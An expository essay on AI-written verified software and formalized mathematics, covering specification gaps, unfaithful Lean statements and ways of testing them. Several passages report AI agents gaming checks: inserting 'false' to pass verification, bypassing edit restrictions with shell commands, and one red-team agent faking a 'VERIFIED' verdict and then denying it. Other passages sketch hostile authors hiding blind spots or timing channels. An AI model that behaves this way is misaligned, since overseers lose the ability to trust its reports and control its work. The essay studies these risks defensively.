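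Web browsers routinely run code from strangers, much of it in WebAssembly, a compact format into which compilers translate languages such as C++ and Rust. Before running a WebAssembly program, the browser checks its types. For example, an instruction that adds two 32-bit integers must come at a point where two such integers are available. The format has no jumps to arbitrary addresses, so this check is quick and needs no separate proof. While the program runs, the browser keeps it within its own block of memory and lets it call only the outside functions that the web page has given it.

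These checks protect the machine but do little to establish whether anyone wants the program. In the late 2010s, for example, some websites used valid WebAssembly to mine cryptocurrency on their visitors' computers.

### When AI writes the program and the proof

Necula and Lee expected the difficulty of generating proofs to be one of the most serious obstacles to wider use of their method. AI is now removing this obstacle. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a template and human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof. The main theorem is that when a program terminates, the compiled version behaves as the original does.

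However, many tools for verifying programs don't produce a proof that a small kernel can check. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turns the program and its specification into a list of logical queries and sends them to a solver called z3. It accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. That result comes with nothing to inspect, and dozens of bugs in z3 have made it wrong. An AI system rewarded for passing verification has a reason to look for more of these bugs. It may not even need one. One model learned to insert the assumption "false" into its programs, which allows any claim to be proved.

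*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set of AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, that build checkers for such solvers' answers. Philipp assumes that any agent may be mistaken or may cheat. An agent may weaken a specification, hide an assumption, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or report a success that never happened. He also treats the solvers, their certificates and the translation into queries as untrusted. His threat model excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

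A person decides what to build and reviews each specification. Agents write the specification in Isabelle, prove in Isabelle that a checker is sound, and use it to generate the checker's code. For nearly every kind of certificate, other agents then write a second, faster checker in Rust. The environment is supposed to stop agents from changing the specification they work from once reviewers have approved it. A separate agent rebuilds and retests all work before it is added, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

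Each result comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of what people still have to trust. The list includes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust, the code that reads input files and prints verdicts, and the specifications. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, of which people reviewed about 5,100 lines of specification. Nobody read the code that reads input files, although the manifest lists it. When Philipp's agents planted 18 errors in one of these file readers, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false results.

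The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. Seventeen of the packages were small examples and the other three were the checkers themselves, so the result covers a narrow range of programs. But the proof that the checkers are correct no longer depends on trusting z3. The checkers also found wrong answers from five solvers.

Philipp then tried to get false claims past the checkers. They rejected every forged certificate, but the tools meant to restrict the agents failed in six places. For example, those tools stopped agents from changing an approved specification with the editing tools, but not with shell commands. An agent that Philipp had told to attack the system changed the code that prints the verdict so that it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp fixed all six failures, but the restricting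 tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. In this system, then, an agent's motives matter less for the proofs than for the software around them, and that software at least could be moved to a computer the agents can't reach.

### Certificates for single actions

The user of an AI agent that approves invoices or books flights may care more about each action than about the program behind it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that such an agent attach to an action a short proof that the action meets a formal policy. The policy is written in logic, a compiler turns it into arithmetic, the agent produces the proof, and the system that receives the request acts only if the proof passes.

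In the arithmetic, 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Take the policy that a payment must equal the invoice and that the approver must be employee 3 or employee 7. For a payment of £500 on a £500 invoice, approved by employee 7, the result is

(500 − 500)² + (7 − 3)² × (7 − 7)² = 0 + 16 × 0 = 0,

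so the payment complies. A payment of £510 would give 100 and fail. A cryptographic proof system can then certify that the result is 0 without the receiver repeating the calculation, and it can keep some of the data secret.

Gabbay calls this a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code. The implementation is still under way. Like the computationally sound proofs described earlier, the scheme works only if nobody can find a false certificate. The policy in the example also doesn't check whether the invoice is accurate, so an agent could pay £500 for goods that never arrived and still certify the payment correctly.

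### A safe filter with a blind spot

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a packet filter that passes every TCP packet for port 22, which administrators use to log in remotely, to a program that looks for intruders. The system supplies a filter that does the following:

1. Read the 8 bytes that start at position 24 of the packet, which include the sender's address.
2. If the packet is an Internet packet from 203.0.113.9, ignore it.
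3. Otherwise, accept the packet if it is a TCP packet for port 22, and ignore it if not.

The filter obeys all four of Necula and Lee's rules: it reads only the packet, writes nothing, jumps only forwards and leaves the reserved registers alone. A valid proof of this will pass any sound checker. But the filter also hides packets sent from 203.0.113.9 from the intrusion-detection program, so whoever controls that address can try passwords all night without the program seeing them.

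In 1996 this hardly mattered. The same application supplied the filter and used the packets, so whoever wrote the filter had no reason to make it reject packets the application needed, and the policy only had to protect the kernel. When an AI system writes the filter, the author and the user are different parties, and a policy that only protects the machine won't stop the filter from rejecting packets the user needs.

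Philipp found the same gap in his own checkers. The specification for one of them requires only that the formula has no solution whenever the checker accepts a certificate. A checker that rejected valid certificates on a secret signal, or that copied its input to an outsider, would still satisfy it. He suggests also requiring a proof that the checker accepts every valid certificate, which would address the secret signal, or an argument about hidden outputs, which would address the copying.

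A similar remedy works for the filter. Proof-carrying code allows a *postcondition*, a requirement on the result. Necula and Lee set theirs to "true", which every result satisfies, but the company could require the filter to accept a packet exactly when it is a TCP packet for port 22. The filter with the blind spot would then have no valid proof. This postcondition is about as short as the request, but for the program that looks for intruders, the company would have to define exactly which packets are suspicious.

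## Writing the specification for verified software

A program with a valid proof of correctness can still fail in use. The specification may omit or misstate something that people wanted, which is called a *specification gap*. The proof may also depend on a false assumption about the machine or network that the program runs on. The checker detects neither problem, because it only compares the program with the specification. An author with bad goals can therefore look for harm that the specification allows, without having to defeat the checker.

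### Sorting four numbers

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts whole numbers into ascending order, and specifies only that no number in the output may be greater than the next. An empty list satisfies this specification, since it contains no neighbours in the wrong order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list therefore counts as correct, and the proof of this is very short.

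Requiring every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input fixes the specification, leaving exactly one valid output for each list of whole numbers. Requiring only as many numbers in the output as in the input would let 0, 0, 0, 0 pass. Requiring the same values as well would still allow 2, 5, 9, 9, because it has four entries and contains 2, 5 and 9, as the input does.

People can discover a misstatement in a specification sooner than an omission. If a sorting specification says "each number is less than the next", no program can satisfy it for a list with two 5s, so every attempt at a proof will fail. Somebody might then try to fix the problem by adding the assumption that the input has no repeated values. The proof would succeed, but the program could do anything with 5, 2, 5, 9.

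Even the repaired specification limits only the result. A program could try every possible order until it found the right one. For 20 numbers there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. The program could use up all the computer's memory. Its running time might depend on the numbers, so anyone who timed it could learn something about them, and a hostile author could choose the delays to encode the data. The program could also send a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the specification or the programming language rules that out. People can write requirements that address all of these problems, but each one makes the specification longer and harder to review.

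### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best early evidence on where verified software fails comes from distributed systems, in which several computers must stay consistent even when machines crash and messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, although the team spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs in particular. The proofs had clearly helped, since mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

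Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, treated the result of a single read from a network connection as a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, which crashed the server. Another crash came from a function generated from verified code, which ran out of stack memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof did not cover how much memory the function used.

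Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One made IronFleet's build tool report success for any program if the prover crashed.

The other two were in specifications. A client that gets no reply sends its request again. If the server doesn't recognise the duplicate, a request to add 1 to a counter may add 2. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include it. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Both sides had a defensible reading of the same technical term, and a gap can survive expert review when readings differ in this way.

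### Two proofs about Wi-Fi

In 2017, the WPA2 protocol protected nearly all secured Wi-Fi networks. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point, and this *handshake* gives them a fresh encryption key. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) describes an attack on the handshake that exploits how it interacts with the encryption. Vanhoef notes that researchers had proved separately that the key stays secret and that the encryption is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in more than a decade.

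The encryption mixes each packet with a stream of random-looking data, computed from the key and a packet counter. As a simplified version, suppose the data are digits and encryption adds them, dropping any tens. If the stream digit is 7, the message digit 4 becomes 1. An attacker who already knows that the message was 4 can work out the 7, which does no harm as long as the device never uses that part of the stream again. The attack forces it to:

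1. The access point sends the third message of the handshake. The device installs the key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, and the device begins to send encrypted data.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
5. The device encrypts new packets with the same stream as before, and the attacker uses a packet with known contents to read them.

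The attacker never learns the key, so both proofs remain true, but they didn't cover when or how often a device should install the key. The WPA2 standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and no formal model was detailed enough to detect these attacks until *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented one in 2020. Before that, nobody had a formal argument that the patches worked.

### A published list of assumptions

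seL4, a small operating system kernel, has one of the best-known correctness proofs. The developers' *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof takes for granted. The proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the machine code as well. It assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the system. It also assumes that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or behave properly. For the part of the argument about how the kernel's own memory accesses behave, readers have to trust that the developers thought of every necessary condition. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover leaks through timing.

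The developers argue that such a list makes trust easier, because people can review a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. That is right for accidental faults, which are no more likely to occur in the listed pieces than elsewhere. But an AI system that wanted to secretly pass information from one program to another on seL4 would read the same list and start with the timing channels on it.

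### Testing a verified compression program

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. That is a strong guarantee against lost data, but a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, because this theorem doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not files that an attacker writes by hand.

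The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude agent's attack on lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. After 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

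One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several billion gigabytes, and the program would try to allocate that much memory and crash. This is a denial-of-service vulnerability, since anyone who can submit a file can stop the program.

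The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes, calculating the sum with 64-bit arithmetic. If *n* was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. The program could then read a practically unlimited amount of data into that block and overwrite whatever was stored next to it. The careless factor checker had the same arithmetic fault. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

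The proofs held up well here, but a single unchecked number in a file header could trigger both bugs. A hostile author who knew of the runtime bug could have written a program that passed every check and overwrote memory when given the right file.

### How often AI can supply the program and the proof

If people write the specification, AI can increasingly write the program and prove that it meets the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark (2025), gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The tasks were in Lean, Verus (a verifier for Rust) and Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier). For most tasks, each model had five attempts and was given the error messages from earlier ones. In the headline figures, a task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so the best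 single model scored noticeably lower.

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |
| Rust with Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |

Most of these tasks asked for a single function. Completing the proof of an existing Dafny program is easier. The best result on a standard set of 782 such programs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a year later, with Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reached 92.7%.

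Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. In 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting met 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8. These results are from August 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

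In five cases, the agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. Ye and colleagues count these programs as correct, and by the specification they are. But like the sorting specification, these specifications didn't require speed, so the agents didn't need bad goals to give it up for an easier proof.

### Specifications written by AI

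Writing specifications is slow, expert work, so people are tempted to have AI write them too. But a verifier can't distinguish a good specification from an empty one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a program whose only postcondition is "true" passes any verifier.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming problems ten times each, using an existing Dafny-based method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed only properties such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification.

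These numbers are not as bad as they look, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model may have copied its form. Most of the programs also worked, as 92.6% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests. But calling a program "verified" added almost nothing to what the tests had shown.

Vempaty and colleagues required every proof in their own system to refer to a written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faults in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. But on the second set, the team also checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the tests. Only 41% met all the additional requirements, including that the postcondition reject wrong outputs.

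A model that sees a program before writing its specification can copy the program's bugs into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models wrote specifications for buggy programs, relatively few of the specifications let the faulty program pass. When one did, the usual reason was that the bug had misled the model, and less often that the specification was too weak. For GPT-5.5, the bug had misled the model in 82% of these cases. For example, if a program should admit everyone aged 18 or over but tests for "over 18", a model that copies the condition from the code will write a specification that the faulty program satisfies. If one untrusted system writes both the program and the specification, the proof shows only that its two outputs are consistent with each other.

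### Testing the specification

The simplest defence is to try the specification on examples before anyone writes the program. For the input 5, 2, 5, 9, a sorting specification should accept the output 2, 5, 5, 9 and reject the empty list, four zeros and 2, 5, 9, 9. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses trusted test cases in this way to grade Rocq specifications written by AI, and finds that models still have great difficulty writing them. *VerusEval* (2026) adds a test for empty specifications that doesn't require a correct one. But somebody has to think of the examples, and a person who would think to test 2, 5, 9, 9 would probably have written the right specification anyway.

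Another way to test a specification is to break a working program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code, such as single statements, and then runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the missing code did. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet, though for one of the three functions they tried it needed 8,015 attempts on average. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) uses deliberately broken programs to test specification statements written by AI, and finds many that hold for both correct and faulty programs, such as "the list has at least 0 entries". This method only works if the program does more than the specification requires. If IronFleet's developers had also forgotten to handle duplicates in the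 code, the tool would have had nothing to disable and would have missed the gap.

People can also prove things about the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to add 1 could leave the counter at any value, which nobody would want. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. They cannot show that a specification is complete, because a specification that requires too little is easy to satisfy.

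Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification should write such tests. Two groups could also write full specifications from the same request, then use a prover to check whether they are equivalent. If one group requires the same values and the other requires the same number of each value, the output 2, 5, 9, 9 satisfies only the first specification, and the groups can discuss which they meant. But if neither group thought of running time, the comparison will not reveal the omission. Two AI systems with similar training are likely to omit the same requirements.

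### Reading a simpler statement than the one proved

The person who requested a program may find a long specification too hard to read, even if it is correct. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) addresses this by requiring AI agents to restate the specification in simpler terms and prove that the specification implies the restatement. For every task, the agents also return the program, the specification, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a set of tests. Lean's kernel checks both proofs.

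The implication has to run from the specification to the restatement, so that any program that meets the specification also meets the restatement. The restatement may then be weaker than what the agents proved, but never stronger. For example, "the output has as many numbers as the input" follows from the repaired sorting specification but not from the original one, which allows an empty list as output. The agents would be unable to prove the implication from the original, which would reveal the gap. A failed proof can also reveal hidden assumptions, because a theorem about lists without repeated values does not imply a statement about all lists.

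People still have to choose what to ask. A producer that picks its own restatements can pick ones that are true and reassuring, and a reader who has seen five may assume a sixth that nobody has proved. Restatements also use defined words, so a simple sentence will mislead the reader if the agents have defined "sorted" oddly. Hickey therefore treats review as questioning. The person asks why an assumption is there, or what happens without it, and the agents have to answer with checked proofs.

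The method also settles the requirements before anyone writes code. A person first describes the aim in ordinary prose. The agents look for contradictions and omissions and interview the person about them, and the answers become the fixed requirements. Hickey's reason for this order is that a specification written after the code only describes the code. This order also guards against the copied bugs that misled GPT-5.5.

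Hickey used the method for five weeks with a small group of Claude agents. They produced a verified compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a processor design, and no person reviewed any of the proofs. Only 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells in the chip design as first submitted came from designs that Lean had checked. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and says the study doesn't show what other people would achieve. Someone who knows what a specification usually omits will ask much better questions.

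AI can help with those questions even if nobody trusts it. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to point out properties that people had forgotten. This is fairly safe because an extra requirement on the output can only rule programs out, so it cannot make a bad program acceptable. An extra assumption about the input can, so it should arouse suspicion. Even extra requirements need a reason, though, because an AI system that knew of a flaw in one encryption library could propose, as a security measure, that every program must use that library.

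## Checking that a formal theorem says what was meant

A theorem's formal statement can go wrong in the same ways as a software specification. The statement is *faithful* if it means what the original text meant. Mathematicians used to write formal statements by hand, but AI systems now do much of this work by *autoformalization*, which translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. If the AI that produces the proof also translates the theorem, it chooses what it has to prove.

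### Translating statements and translating proofs

An AI system can translate a theorem's statement, its proof or both, and the risks differ. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for every *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to translate that proof into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof.

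An unfaithful translation of the proof does no harm to someone who only wants the theorem. The kernel checks the Lean proof against the Lean statement, not the written argument, so a mistranslated proof either fails or is another valid proof. But if the statement is mistranslated, the kernel can certify a different theorem. Only the statement and every definition it uses therefore have to be faithful. Someone who wants to know whether the written proof is correct also needs a faithful translation of the proof.

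### Statements that compile but mean something else

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean file, beginning with whether its statement matches the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that covers all natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 with *n* = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles this version, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile.

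Like the sorting specification that no program could satisfy, this mistake would be discovered when every attempt at a proof failed. A misstatement that is easier to prove than the original is more dangerous. The even Goldbach conjecture, for numbers from 6 upwards, is that every even number *n* is the sum of two odd primes *p* and *q*. For example, 20 is 7 + 13. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a fake version in which (*p* + *q*) − *n* only has to be 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the fake version for every *n*, including 20.

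Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it is a valid proof of the fake statement. Adding more kernels would not help, since they would all check the same statement. Bugs in the kernels are a separate danger. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the correct total for only one of them, 6.

A translator can change a theorem's meaning by reordering phrases or omitting a condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a highest value. In the faithful version, there is a point *x* such that, for every point *y*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). If the translator swaps the two phrases, the claim becomes that for every *y* there is an *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), which is trivial because *x* can be *y* itself. A third version omits the requirement that the set contain at least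 one point, so it is false for the empty set.

Lean's libraries also assign default values to expressions that mathematicians would call undefined. In one textbook theorem, a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each must also contain the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of 1. The textbook takes for granted that the matrices have inverses, but an AI translation left this out. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but lacks the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even people looking for errors can disagree about them.

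### The amount a person has to read

According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each result. On Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

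OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the other statements are wrong. But nobody had checked them all systematically, and a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume too much. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) mention a subtler case from OpenAI's collection, where the paper requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version does not. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its documentation.

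People can skip the proofs and check only the statements, which are much shorter. The ten earlier results that OpenAI released in August 2026 had 20.6 megabytes of proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, according to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026). However, those statements contained 218 custom definitions that the Lean community had not vetted. Four weeks later, people were still disputing whether one of the ten formalizations correctly expressed the claimed result.

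Some famous statements take far more reading. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, whose definitions human experts check. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked how the library defines those groups.

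Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for this statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes sense for accidental errors, because if a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a producer could deliberately make the theorem easier by defining one entry on the list so broadly that it covered groups the producer had not managed to classify, and the proof would then pass.

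Software can find the definitions that matter. Qiu and colleagues report that a tool called Lean Compass reduced 227 linked items to 14 for a person to check for the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion. The risk that a formal statement doesn't say what was meant also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that this risk is low for conjectures about sequences of whole numbers because they mostly use elementary operations.

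Another advantage of well-known problems is that people can agree on the statement before anyone has a proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, calls for "challenge files" that contain a trusted statement with the proof left blank. In the same online discussion, Timothy Chow warns that an arbitrary lemma from a preprint is much harder to handle because a referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches it.

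### A certified theorem and an uncertified paper

OpenAI's theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had a trusted statement of this kind. The theorem is that a smooth flow under a suitable outside force can break down in finite time. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of problems in Lean that already included this one. OpenAI used that statement with only technical changes, such as notation, so its model did not determine what it had to prove.

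However, the Lean proof differs from the proof in OpenAI's paper. Bastounis and colleagues found that a lemma in the paper gives a stronger bound than its closest Lean counterparts. To control *m* derivatives of an equation's solution, the paper's lemma requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of the input function, while the Lean version requires bounds on *m* + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a cruder sum. Both proofs split the input into waves, one for each point *k* of a two-dimensional grid, with finer ripples further from the centre. In the paper, the argument runs roughly like this:

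1. A bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of the input makes each wave at most about 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4) in size, where |*k*| is the distance from the centre.
2. Solving the equation can multiply that by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|^*m*. This leaves 1/|*k*|³.
3. The number of grid points at a distance of about *r* is proportional to *r*, so the total is at most a multiple of the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite.

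The Lean proof uses a sum with 1/|*k*|⁴, so it has to start with one more derivative. In the part about the fluid's pressure, it reaches a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. The Lean proof certifies the theorem, which is what most people cared about, but not the paper's argument. A mathematician who used the *m* + 4 bound in other work would be relying on uncertified text from an untrusted author.

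Human formalizers change proofs too. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) explains that in a project on sphere packing, they replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, comes with two written proofs. Only one of the two routes has a Lean proof, according to *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026). The result would still hold if the other contained an error.

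### Ambiguity and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation. A textbook might pick a polynomial *p* from a long list and define *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remark that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is trivially true if *N* exists. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such *N*, so *r* is undefined.

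The polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* has a solution for every *n* (*x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0), so *N* does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that used this function would set *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean would accept the remark as proved.

Deciding whether *N* exists is harder than the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, but suppose some device could. For any single *n*, the device could determine whether the equation has a solution, because a program that searches for one stops exactly when it finds one. Somebody could then test *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the device finds an *n* with no solution. If *N* doesn't exist, that search never ends, and the theorem shows that no other method using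 the device succeeds in every case either. More complicated definitions make the question harder still, without limit.

The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem. It applies to a translator that must answer every such text with either a faithful translation or a refusal, not to one that can also answer "I don't know". A translator can also avoid the problem by writing the hidden assumption into the statement, as in "such an *n* exists, and for the smallest one, …". A program can do this without knowing whether *N* exists, which leaves the hard question to whoever has to prove the statement. Bastounis and colleagues would not count this as a faithful translation, because they hold that a text about a nonexistent number has none. But it is safer for someone who wants to rely on the result, because if *N* doesn't exist, no proof will pass.

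The theorem also concerns the worst case over an infinite list of texts, so it does not show how often real papers contain such traps. It rules out a perfect automatic translator for all of mathematics, but relying on certified outputs only requires that people can check one statement at a time.

### How often translations are wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured error rates in translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They built an agent on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and revise its translation when Lean reported an error. Lean accepted 198 of its translations, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of those, more than a quarter, did not match the original statements.

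Lean's error messages led the agent to produce more correct statements, but also more wrong ones that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and two AI judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but that the judges did not accept rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises a statement until it compiles will sometimes succeed by changing the meaning.

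Newer models make far fewer errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% and 96% of the statements to compile on the first attempt. GPT-5.2, now acting as the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but other models reviewed those more closely and classified only 4 as real errors. But nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

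Research mathematics is harder to state. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed every statement in depth and then ran AI audits, which found mistakes in 11. For another 7, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For instance, one theorem sets an upper limit on a positive number, but in an extreme case that limit is 0.

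Results can be much worse when AI also does most of the checking. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as done, but a reader, Jack McCarthy, could not find one without a fatal error.

Collections of test problems contain similar errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 problems in a widely used set that are impossible to prove as written because of slips such as missing brackets. The Formal Conjectures collection has several thousand statements, and its contributors had corrected 511 misstatements by 2 October 2026.

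Sometimes the original text is unclear. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some loosely worded, and AI systems have solved several. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first AI proof settled one possible reading of the problem. Participants in an online forum then identified the intended reading, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. The Lean statement of problem 124 accidentally contained an extra assumption, but the AI did not use it, so the proof also covered the intended problem.

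### Testing a statement

As with software specifications, people can test each definition on examples. Someone who has defined "prime" in Lean can prove that 7 is prime and 9 is not. The Formal Conjectures collection contains 2,144 such test statements. Its maintainers also run AI provers on the whole collection, and when a prover proves or disproves a statement, the usual reason is that the statement was formalized incorrectly. The provers would catch the fake Goldbach statement at once, since its proof only has to name the primes 3 and 3.

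Back-translation tests the meaning more directly. In one check in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an AI system that sees only the Lean statement translates it into ordinary language, and a second system compares the translation with the textbook. Because the first system hasn't seen the textbook, it can't read the intended meaning into a faulty statement.

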